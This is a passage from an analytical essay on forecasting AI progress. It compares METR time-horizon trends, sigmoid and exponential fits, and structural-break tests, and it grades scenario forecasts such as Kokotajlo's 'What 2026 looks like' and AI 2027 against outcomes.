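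METR (2026) revised the tasks in January, bringing the total to 228, and remeasured many of the models. The table below gives horizons in hours and uses the new measurements where they exist. Both forecasts start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest frontier model at the time of the announcement, which has a one-hour horizon on the revised tasks. The first forecast assumes that horizons double every 207 days, and the second assumes every 143 days, the doubling time Kwa and colleagues found for models from 2024.

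| Model | Release | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 143 days | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.3 (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 | 5.4 | About 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.9 | 7.2 | At least 16 (8.5–55) |

The seven-month trend was too low for every model, and for Mythos by a factor of about four. It would have reached 16 hours in June 2027, 14 months after Mythos came out. The faster trend was about five months late. Both did much better than a forecast of no change, which would have been too low for Mythos by a factor of 16.

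On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, while the two trends gave 140 and 210, so the revised tasks are not the main reason for the miss. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released five days earlier, had a horizon of 173 minutes, which is between the two trends, so judging them by one model could easily have led to the opposite verdict.

These are also not four independent tests. An unusually easy set of tasks would lengthen every model's horizon, so the errors are correlated. Kwa and colleagues point out that this makes the slope more certain than any single horizon. METR also does not measure every model. It has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. Omitting a model affects a plot of the frontier only if the model is strong, in which case progress can look slower than it was.

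The figure for Mythos comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, which reports that METR tested an early version in March 2026. In May, METR added Mythos, the last model on its plot, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those.

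Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, used the relationship between other models' benchmark scores and their time horizons to predict a 16-hour horizon for Mythos before METR published its result. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* forecast 87 hours. METR's interval includes 16 hours and excludes 87, but "at least 16" is a minimum, so it can't confirm that 16 was right. Donahue's method also needs a model's benchmark scores, so it could not have predicted when a model like Mythos would appear.

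Kwa and colleagues had also estimated when a model would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their 80 percent interval ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. If Mythos did have a horizon of 16 hours, reaching 167 would take 3.4 more doublings. Even at 207 days per doubling, that would happen in March 2028, before the interval begins. The interval was too narrow because it accounted for uncertainty about the old trend but not for the chance of a new one.

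### A sigmoid with its turning point in the past

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's own data supported a slowdown about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 frontier models:

h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

where d is the release date and γ, δ₁ and δ₂ are constants. Growth on a sigmoid is fastest at its inflection point and slows from then on. The fit put that point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

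These errors are in-sample, since the curve was fitted to all 15 models. The sigmoid also has three constants, while the exponential has two. The largest problem is that Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to horizons in minutes and measured both curves' errors in minutes, whereas METR had fitted the exponential to the logarithms of the horizons.

When a curve is fitted to time horizons in minutes, the newest models determine almost all of the fit. A curve that is 10 percent too high for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max misses by 17 minutes, which adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors. Giving GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of two adds less than 0.1, though on a logarithmic scale this tenfold error is far larger than the other. A sigmoid that passes close to the 2025 models and has its inflection point in June 2025 gives GPT-2 a horizon well under a millisecond, but this adds almost nothing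 to the squared error in minutes.

The paper's other results show how much the fitting method matters. Ge and colleagues also built a model that multiplies a language model's basic ability by a contribution from reasoning. They tried three types of curve for the two parts and fitted each version directly to successes and failures on the tasks.

| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error in minutes |
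|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Horizons in minutes | 27 |
| Basic ability and reasoning, both sigmoids | Task results | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Basic ability and reasoning, both splines | Task results | 512 |
| Basic ability and reasoning, both exponentials | Task results | 2,875 |

The version in the last row can match METR's exponential almost exactly if the contribution from reasoning is very small. If both curves had been fitted to minimize the same error, its error could not have been noticeably larger than the exponential's. It is eight times as large, so the ranking in the table partly reflects differences in what each curve was fitted to minimize.

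A rough calculation from METR's published horizons gives a fairer comparison. Fitting an exponential to the same models' horizons in minutes lowers its error from 340 to about 75. The sigmoid still fits better, but most of the gap is gone, and the rest is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. The sigmoid typically misses by about five minutes, while METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes.

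The sigmoid also implies a ceiling on the horizon, which can be tested against later models. At the inflection point σ equals one half, so the horizon is γ/2. The curve can never rise above γ, so the ceiling is twice the horizon at the inflection point. On the original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 in July. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes at the 6 June inflection point, which puts the ceiling at roughly three and a half hours.

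Opus 4.5 was already above that level, at 4.8 hours. METR had published the result in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, but its list of 15 models stops at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The interval for Opus 4.5 included the ceiling, so that result alone would not have ruled out the sigmoid. The Mythos result did, because even the lower end of its interval, 8.5 hours, is well over twice the ceiling.

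The exponential and the sigmoid gave similar forecasts of the time horizon for April 2026. The exponential, which doubles every seven months, gave nearly four hours and the sigmoid a little over three. Both were far too low, but the exponential does reach 16 hours at a later date, while the sigmoid levels off below 16 hours.

Ge and colleagues did not present the curve as a forecast. They call the comparison of errors unfair, list the in-sample fit as a limitation and say that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was. METR explains on its web page that the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the logistic curve's ceiling enormously. This makes the sigmoid fragile as well.

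The version with two sigmoids is harder to judge because its main claim is that growth would level off after mid-2026, and METR's plot ended before then. It places the inflection for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. It stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so it was probably too low for Mythos as well.

### Better predictions for tasks, not for dates

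Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used out-of-sample data, which Ge and colleagues had not. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and asked how well human time predicts whether an AI will complete a task. Their baseline was a version of METR's method in which success falls with task length at the same rate for every AI:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log t

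where α is the AI's ability and β is shared. This assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log t with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, and required only that longer tasks never become easier. A second model also allowed for tasks that are unusually hard for their length and for similarities between related tasks.

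Nguyen and Fithian tested the models by cross-validation. They divided METR's 79 families of related tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, into five sets. They fitted each model on four sets, scored its predictions on the fifth, and repeated this until each set had served as the test. Keeping each family in one set prevents leakage, because a model fitted to results for one crossword task has an unfair advantage in predicting results for another.

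Both new models had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 measures. The measures come from applying four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks to the same predictions, so they aren't 12 separate successes. For most individual AIs, the improvement couldn't be distinguished from zero, but the evidence is stronger when the AIs are pooled. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each AI and found no improvement, which suggests that sharing one curve among 26 AIs helped avoid overfitting.

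The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in that range are hardly any harder for an AI. Improving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's plot. The new method changes the estimates most for models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original intervals. The old and new methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest AIs.

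METR's plot may therefore show something slightly different from time horizons. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of α, the ability of each AI, the results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the new time horizons did. By assuming a straight line through the flat stretch, METR had in effect plotted each AI's general ability on these tasks, expressed in minutes.

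None of this tests the forecast, because all 26 AIs contributed to the fit and only tasks were held out. The fit did not use release dates, which were added only for the plot. Better scores on held-out tasks are evidence about how a known AI will do on a new two-hour task, but not about when some future AI will handle a two-week one. Testing the forecast would take a rolling test. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth.

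### No natural scale for capability

People who argue over which curve fits assume that the vertical axis measures the right thing. One objection is that AI capability has no natural unit, so whether it grows exponentially has no definite answer. By contrast, a one-degree rise in temperature is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. A time horizon can show that one model is better than another, but not obviously by how much.

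Between the two most recent models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew from 5.3 to about 12 hours. That increase is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5 if progress is measured in hours, but about 8 percent of the progress since GPT-2 if it is measured in doublings. The data don't determine which description is right.

The exponential trend might even reflect how long tasks take people more than how AI improves. People's completion times for the same task vary by multiples, and those times may grow exponentially as tasks become harder. If they do, an AI whose ability rises steadily will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

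Time horizons also depend on which people are timed. Kwa and colleagues found that on a few real software problems from METR's own work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If people took 10 times as long on every task, every horizon would be 10 times as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. If the ratio differs between short and long tasks, the doubling time changes too.

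Kwa and colleagues ran into this when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified. Using the benchmark's own time estimates, they found that the horizon doubled about every 70 days, about half the 143 days they had found on their own tasks for models from 2024. The likely cause was that the estimates were too low for easy problems. For problems listed as taking under 15 minutes, they assumed about four minutes, but contractors who tried four of these problems averaged 33 minutes. The estimates for problems of one to four hours were about right. Weaker models, which solve mostly the easy problems, therefore received horizons that were too short, and progress looked faster than it was.

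The Epoch Capabilities Index uses another scale, the one from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which assumes that

score = σ(α·(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A program finds the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Capability on this scale rises roughly in a straight line over time. The paper also found that a model's time horizon is close to an exponential function of its capability, doubling with every 0.19 units. The same progress is thus linear on Epoch's scale and exponential on METR's.

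This objection doesn't apply to forecasts that are specific enough. "A model will reach 16 hours on these tasks by April 2026" is true or false whatever the units mean. But a claim that capability itself is growing exponentially, or that it has started to level off, depends on a choice of scale that the data can't determine.

### Has progress sped up since 2024?

A speed-up in progress would explain why the seven-month trend fell behind, and researchers suspected one early. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). They had little confidence in a separate trend for 2024 and 2025, which rested on only seven frontier models, and they left a formal test for a change in slope to future work.

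The revised tasks made the recent pace look faster still. METR's doubling times in January 2026 were:

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row did not change partly because METR reused the original horizons of the three oldest models instead of measuring them again. Among the other models, the revision lowered the horizons of older ones and raised those of newer ones. From a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the doubling time is 159 days on the original tasks and 109 days on the revised ones. METR said it had updated the tasks without rigid selection criteria and that the new ones probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The size of the acceleration therefore depends partly on which tasks METR happened to add.

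"A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" looked for an acceleration in Epoch's data by fitting two straight lines that meet at a break, with the date of the break estimated from the data. The estimated date was April 2024, with capability rising by 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 afterwards. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold increase that had been set as the threshold for detection.

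Because the program chose the break date, the result needs a stricter test than a break at a date fixed beforehand would. Choosing the best date is like choosing the best of N strategies, except that the trials overlap heavily, since neighbouring dates give nearly the same two lines.

The standard solution comes from two econometricians, Richard Quandt and Donald Andrews:

1. List the possible break dates, leaving out those close to either end, where one of the two lines would have too little data.
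2. For each date, calculate how much a change of slope improves the fit, relative to the remaining noise.
3. Take the largest of these values.
4. Compare it with the largest value that a series with no break would produce by chance.

The 5 percent threshold rises from 3.8 to about 8.7 for one coefficient in a long series, with the first and last 15 percent of dates left out. A date found by searching must therefore look significant at about the 0.3 percent level to count as significant at 5 percent. These thresholds do not strictly apply to a short record with a time trend, so an analyst with about a dozen frontier models should simulate step 4 instead of relying on them.

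The Epoch paper ran a related simulation. On artificial data with no acceleration, its method still reported one 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. If someone thought an acceleration was as likely as not, a detection would raise the probability only to 72 percent, even if the method never missed a real one. The historical data did not reach the threshold for a detection. The paper recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations, which should then be checked against other evidence.

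METR's data may not supply that evidence, because they cover many of the same models as the other measure and could share a distortion. In 2024 developers began to train models to reason, and researchers introduced many new benchmarks that required reasoning. If these benchmarks separate strong models more sharply than the older ones did, combining the two kinds can produce a bend in the trend even when ability rises at a constant rate. METR also combines different kinds of tasks, switching from very short tasks to HCAST at a task length of about one minute.

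Models released after January 2026 are better evidence, because METR had already published the three rates. Starting from Opus 4.5, the rates on the revised tasks give the following horizons in hours:

| Doubling time | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| 131 days | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| 89 days | 9.4 | 15.1 |
| METR's estimate | About 12 | At least 16 |

The fastest rate came closest both times but still predicted too little growth. The comparison is approximate because METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March 2026, after publishing the three rates. It also covers only four months, and METR's interval for Mythos begins at 8.5 hours, so the data can't quite exclude even the slowest rate.

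Over the longer record, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos, the time horizon doubled at least four times in 407 days, or at least once every 102 days on average. If the true horizon of Mythos was only 8.5 hours, the doubling time was still about 132 days, much shorter than seven months. The comparison starts with the newest frontier model at the time of METR's announcement, so it does not depend on searching for a start date.

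Growth in time horizons was therefore faster after early 2025 than the original trend implied. When the change began is less clear. If the earlier date, April 2024, is right, reasoning models can't have started the acceleration, because OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September 2024. A gradual increase in pace would also produce a best-fitting break somewhere in the middle of the record, even if nothing in particular happened on that date.

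## Scenario forecasts and forecasting contests

Someone who publishes a detailed scenario of AI progress over the coming years has made a registered prediction, which in principle is better evidence than any backtest. In practice, readers tend to hear of a scenario only after parts of it have come true, and they seldom learn how many others failed.

### A scenario written in 2021

The best-known example comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and then founded AI Futures Project. In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, wrote an imagined history of 2022 to 2026. He wrote the most plausible 2022 he could, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. He gave no probabilities and expected the real world to diverge quickly. These are some of the claims that a reader can check:

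| Year in the scenario | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 |
| 2023 | Revenue covers training costs within about a year | OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $2 billion |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Grok-2 used about 3 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | The US restricted exports in late 2022 |
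| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse |
| 2024 | Hype fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Growth continued |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | An AI called Cicero did so in 2022 |
| 2025 | Developers make models run longer before answering instead of making them bigger | Broadly right |
| 2026 | AI assistants do useful economic work | Broadly right |
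| 2026 | The internet splits into zones with their own censorship and propaganda | Did not happen |

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, by then a co-author of Kokotajlo's, wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed several exceptions. Kokotajlo was more reserved when Collier (2026) went through the scenario with him year by year for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He agreed that he had basically missed on propaganda and had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. He had also expected developers to produce agents by training language models on games, but they used coding, mathematics and web research problems. He thought he "kind of got lucky" on the exact years.

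*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) gives one reader's grades for 35 claims from the first three years of the scenario, each scored from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Its printed totals contain a mistake, but the rows add up to 19 claims fully right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The share fully right fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 50 percent for 2023 and 44 percent for 2024, as one would expect when each year of the scenario builds on the last.

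The grader spent about an hour on the check, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after talking to Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues. One of the 35 claims was "The hype is building," and it is hard to say what would have made that false. Hindsight may also have biased the difficulty marks, because the grader already knew which claims had come true.

Another judge could easily have given different marks. The grader counted the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive predictions, while Collier counted it as a miss because developers did train some bigger models.

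Ray Kurzweil's record is an older example of how a forecaster's score depends on the grader. In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86 percent as correct or essentially correct. Outside volunteers later scored his predictions for that year much lower. His most famous forecast, human-level AI in 2029, is still open and would be only a single success if it proved right. According to Erdil (2025) in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Kurzweil made that forecast by estimating in 1999 that the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second, then applying Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power.

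### One success among 200 forecasters

If 200 people publish forecasts about AI, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of matching events by luck, the probability that at least one of them appears to have foreseen events is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 percent. Finance has the same problem when analysts test many trading strategies and pick the one with the best past results.

The result depends on N, the number of comparable forecasts made in 2021, which nobody knows. Kokotajlo challenged his future critics to produce a scenario from that year that was as detailed as his and more accurate. If only ten people wrote anything comparable, the chance of at least one lucky match falls to 18 percent. Many more people made short or vague predictions about AI, but people admire a vague prediction less when it comes true, so it is unclear whether these should be counted.

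Even among 200 forecasters, one who succeeds may well be skilled. If ten of them are skilled and each has a 50 percent chance of matching events, while the other 190 each have a 2 percent chance, then on average five skilled forecasters and about four lucky ones will succeed. A forecaster who succeeded would then have a 57 percent chance of being skilled, up from 5 percent before the outcome, and a 43 percent chance of having just been lucky.

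A forecast's success is less likely to be luck if the forecast made many specific claims. If 20 claims were unrelated and each had an even chance of coming true, a guesser would get them all right about once in a million attempts. But the claims in a scenario are related. Once Kokotajlo had assumed that chatbots would spread quickly, his claims about hype, revenue and new start-ups largely followed.

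Compound predictions also need care. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own past predictions, predicted that President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump issued an order against state laws, but the reviewers found no such ruling, which was arguably the harder part to foresee. They graded the prediction "partial".

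Stated probabilities help because they let a grader penalize overconfidence. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster chose five tasks that AI had about an 80 percent chance of doing by the end of the year and five harder ones with about a 20 percent chance. If the probabilities are sound, AI should do about four of the first group and one of the second. Five tasks per group are too few for a strict test, since even with perfectly calibrated probabilities, AI would have a 33 percent chance of doing all five easier tasks.

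The best protection against mistaking luck for skill is a second forecast, made after the forecaster has become known for the first. If all 200 forecasters were guessing, one who had succeeded once would have a 2 percent chance of succeeding again, and the chance that at least one of the 200 would succeed twice is about 8 percent. Kokotajlo has made such a second forecast.

### AI 2027 and its grades

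In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published a new scenario, *AI 2027*. In it, a fictional American company's AI systems take over its programming and then its research, which leads to superintelligence in 2027. The authors said their goal was predictive accuracy.

They considered 2027 the single most likely year for this to happen (their modal year), but their medians were later. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match top human experts at almost any task, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Lifland said in AXRP's podcast episode *50* (2026) that the team tried to choose the most likely option for the main events but had to invent many details. They gave a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals that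 the AIs develop in the story. A fair grader would therefore give more weight to the main events than to those details.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own 2025 predictions in February 2026. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
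| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April. Its valuation took about six months to reach $500 billion instead of the predicted two, roughly one third of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule. Across all the numbers, AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

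That figure depends on how the results are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The 15 predictions together have a mean pace of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The authors thought a simple average gave computing power too much weight, so they averaged within categories first. They chose this method after seeing the results, but it lowered their grade. In July 2026 they reported that newer data pointed to a pace of about 75 percent.

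They judged most of the written predictions to be on schedule, but some of these were easy. The scenario describes companies training their models to follow a written specification of good behavior, which the authors admit was already true when they published. Other statements were vague. For example, the scenario predicted that developers would update their models "frequently", and one reader objected that it never specified how often.

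For the first year, the authors predicted the right direction but too fast a pace. That is a reasonable result for a registered prediction, but many people expected AI agents to improve in 2025, so the authors deserve little credit for the direction alone.

### The growth curve behind the date

A separate forecast, written chiefly by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, supported the choice of 2027. It estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's programming 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. One version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability until it reached a level that seemed sufficient for a superhuman coder.

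In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model. The main target was a "superexponential" curve, to which the forecasters gave a probability of about 40 percent. The curve starts with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

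t = 4.5·(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45·(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large n becomes, t never exceeds 45 months. Solving for the horizon gives

H(t) = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.6

which becomes infinite at 45 months, around the end of 2028. It does so for any starting horizon, even a nanosecond, so the present ability of AI has no effect on the date at which the curve explodes.

The accelerating curve also reduces the effect of disagreement about how capable a superhuman coder must be. Jurkovic set the required horizon at one and a half months of work, and Lifland set it at ten years, 80 times as long. Those levels would be 28 months apart with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, but they are less than eight months apart on the accelerating curve.

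The forecasters gave several reasons to expect acceleration, including that going from week-long to year-long tasks may take less extra skill than going from hour-long to week-long ones, and that growth had been faster since 2024. titotal replied that neither reason supports this particular formula. To show how little the data constrain the choice, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's record. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The model's "exponential" alternative also accelerated, because the simulation added a further speed-up from AI helping with research.

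The forecasters preferred another version of the model, which began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research tasks. They had fitted an S-curve to past scores, setting its ceiling by hand, but the simulation used each forecaster's own estimate of the date instead of the fit. Their write-up listed these estimates, but titotal thought it gave readers the impression that the date came from the curve.

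titotal also ran the model backwards. It assumed that AI was making research 1.1 times as fast in 2025, and its formula then implies that research was about two thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI in that period was 3 to 30 percent. A reader of the critique made a good objection to this test. The formula gives a factor below 1 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools slowed researchers down, and researchers would simply not have used such tools. If the factor is never allowed to fall below 1, the gain since 2022 is 10 percent, well within Jurkovic's range. The backward projection is therefore weaker evidence against the model than the arbitrary shape of its main curve.

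The most serious finding was that the curve on a graph the team had used to present its forecast did not come from the model. One author explained that the curve made each doubling 15 percent shorter than the last, not 10, and that the team had chosen this value so that superhuman coders would arrive at about the right time for the story. The curve's agreement with the 2027 date was therefore not evidence for that date, but members of the team had cited new results near the curve as mild support for their forecast.

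### The reply and the revisions

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted part of the critique and paid titotal a $500 reward. They agreed that the graph did not represent the model, and they withdrew one argument for acceleration. But they held to their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They argued that forecasters should include important influences even where data are missing, and should adjust a fitted curve when they know something it leaves out. They also said that even without the accelerating curve, the model gave more than a 10 percent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

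This is a fair defence of using judgment, since leaving out an influence amounts to assuming that it is zero. But the model is still not independent evidence for the judgment, because forecasters who set many values by hand can steer the output towards what they already believe. Lifland agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason for distrust.

The authors have since revised their dates in both directions:

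| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (had been late 2029) | Earlier by a similar amount |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI that a leading company would keep using for coding even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers to do so. A superhuman AI researcher is the same idea applied to research staff.

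The method changed along with the dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in August that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also noted that the assumed amount of acceleration could change the answer vastly, which had been titotal's main point. They added two ways to estimate the date, one from company revenue and one from how much AI speeds up programmers, and preferred the second.

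In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that their 2025 scenario did not reach until five months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

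The new forecast of 2027 does not confirm the old one, because the authors revised it in response to new evidence and the event has not happened.

### What could tell the model from a simple trend

Most of the results so far would look much the same under the accelerating curve as under steady exponential growth. The table starts all three curves at 15 minutes in April 2025 and leaves out the model's extra allowance for AI speeding up research. The first curve uses METR's doubling time for horizons at 80 percent reliability.

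| Date | Doubling every 204 days | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 0.9 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| April 2027 | 3 hours | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| April 2028 | 10 hours | 64 hours | About 9,900 hours |

The last model on METR's plot came out in April 2026. By then the accelerating curve was only about 20 percent above a steady curve that started at the same pace, far less than the uncertainty in a single measurement. The two curves don't separate clearly until 2027. Results from 2025 and early 2026 can therefore be evidence against METR's slower trend, but they can't show that the accelerating formula was right. An AI 2027 author later said that a faster exponential would have led to much the same conclusion and attracted less criticism.

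The result also depends on the comparison used. AI Futures Project reported in February 2026 that time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run among those in which the original model had superhuman coders arriving in March 2027. The same horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace predicted in the faulty graph. AI Futures Project selected the typical run after publication and adjusted it for METR's revised tasks, so the 1.04 figure is weaker evidence than a registered prediction that came true.

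METR's estimate for Anthropic is a more useful test than a trend line for time horizons, which doesn't explain why progress happens. AI 2027 predicted that AI would speed up AI research, which would then speed up AI progress. On this point, the 2025 story came closer to METR's estimate than the more elaborate model its authors were using in August 2026.

But the measurement is rough. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the lower end AI would account for only about 1.2 times. In February the authors had found the help from AI far behind schedule, at 17 percent of what they had predicted by one critic's reading of their figures. Nine months later the same measure was five months ahead of schedule, so it should not settle the matter alone.

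Other evidence from inside the companies points the opposite way. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with task lengths that OpenAI and Google had measured in their own research. At 80 percent reliability, the AI 2027 curve was more than 110 times too high for both companies. The curve was a forecast for METR's tidier test tasks, so this is not strictly a failed prediction. But AI 2027 used the curve to estimate when AI could take over real research, and a gap this large matters a great deal for that estimate. Both findings could be true if AI greatly speeds up some parts of research but still fails at long, messy projects.

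### Contests that record every forecast

A contest or survey removes the problem of picking out a successful forecaster afterwards, because the organizers keep every forecast and can report the median. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organized a contest on the platform Hypermind that offered prize money for predicting benchmark scores. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, and 80 experts on AI and other risks. The AI 2025 survey later asked for forecasts of that year's benchmark scores and revenues.

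| Forecast | Panel | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | Hypermind | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| MMLU score, June 2022 | Hypermind | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters | 2035 | 2025 | Too late |
| Same | Experts | 2030 | 2025 | Too late |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | 88% | 81% | Too high |
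| AI companies' combined revenue, 2025 | AI 2025 survey | About half the outcome | – | Too low |

The forecasters' most striking miss was on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best score was 6.9 percent when the contest began. They expected it to almost double in a year, but it rose sevenfold, to a level of about 50 percent that they had not expected until 2025. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland wrote afterwards that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on both MATH and MMLU, and he moved his median for transformative AI from 2060 to about 2050.

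In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent probability that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and experts assigned 24.6 percent. Low probabilities for all four outcomes suggest a common cause rather than bad luck, although two of the benchmarks tested mathematics, and a single advance could have raised scores on both.

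Selection among forecasters cannot explain these results, because nobody picked the pessimists after the fact and the median describes the whole panel. When most of a panel errs in the same direction, its members probably shared an assumption, for example that progress would continue at the pace of the previous few years. Adding more forecasters who held that assumption would not have corrected the error.

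Selection can still affect which questions people remember. In Steinhardt's contest, progress on a benchmark for image recognition under deliberate interference was slower than forecasters expected, but that benchmark gets far less attention than MATH. Forecasts in the 2025 survey were too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for revenue, so they do not show consistent underestimation either.

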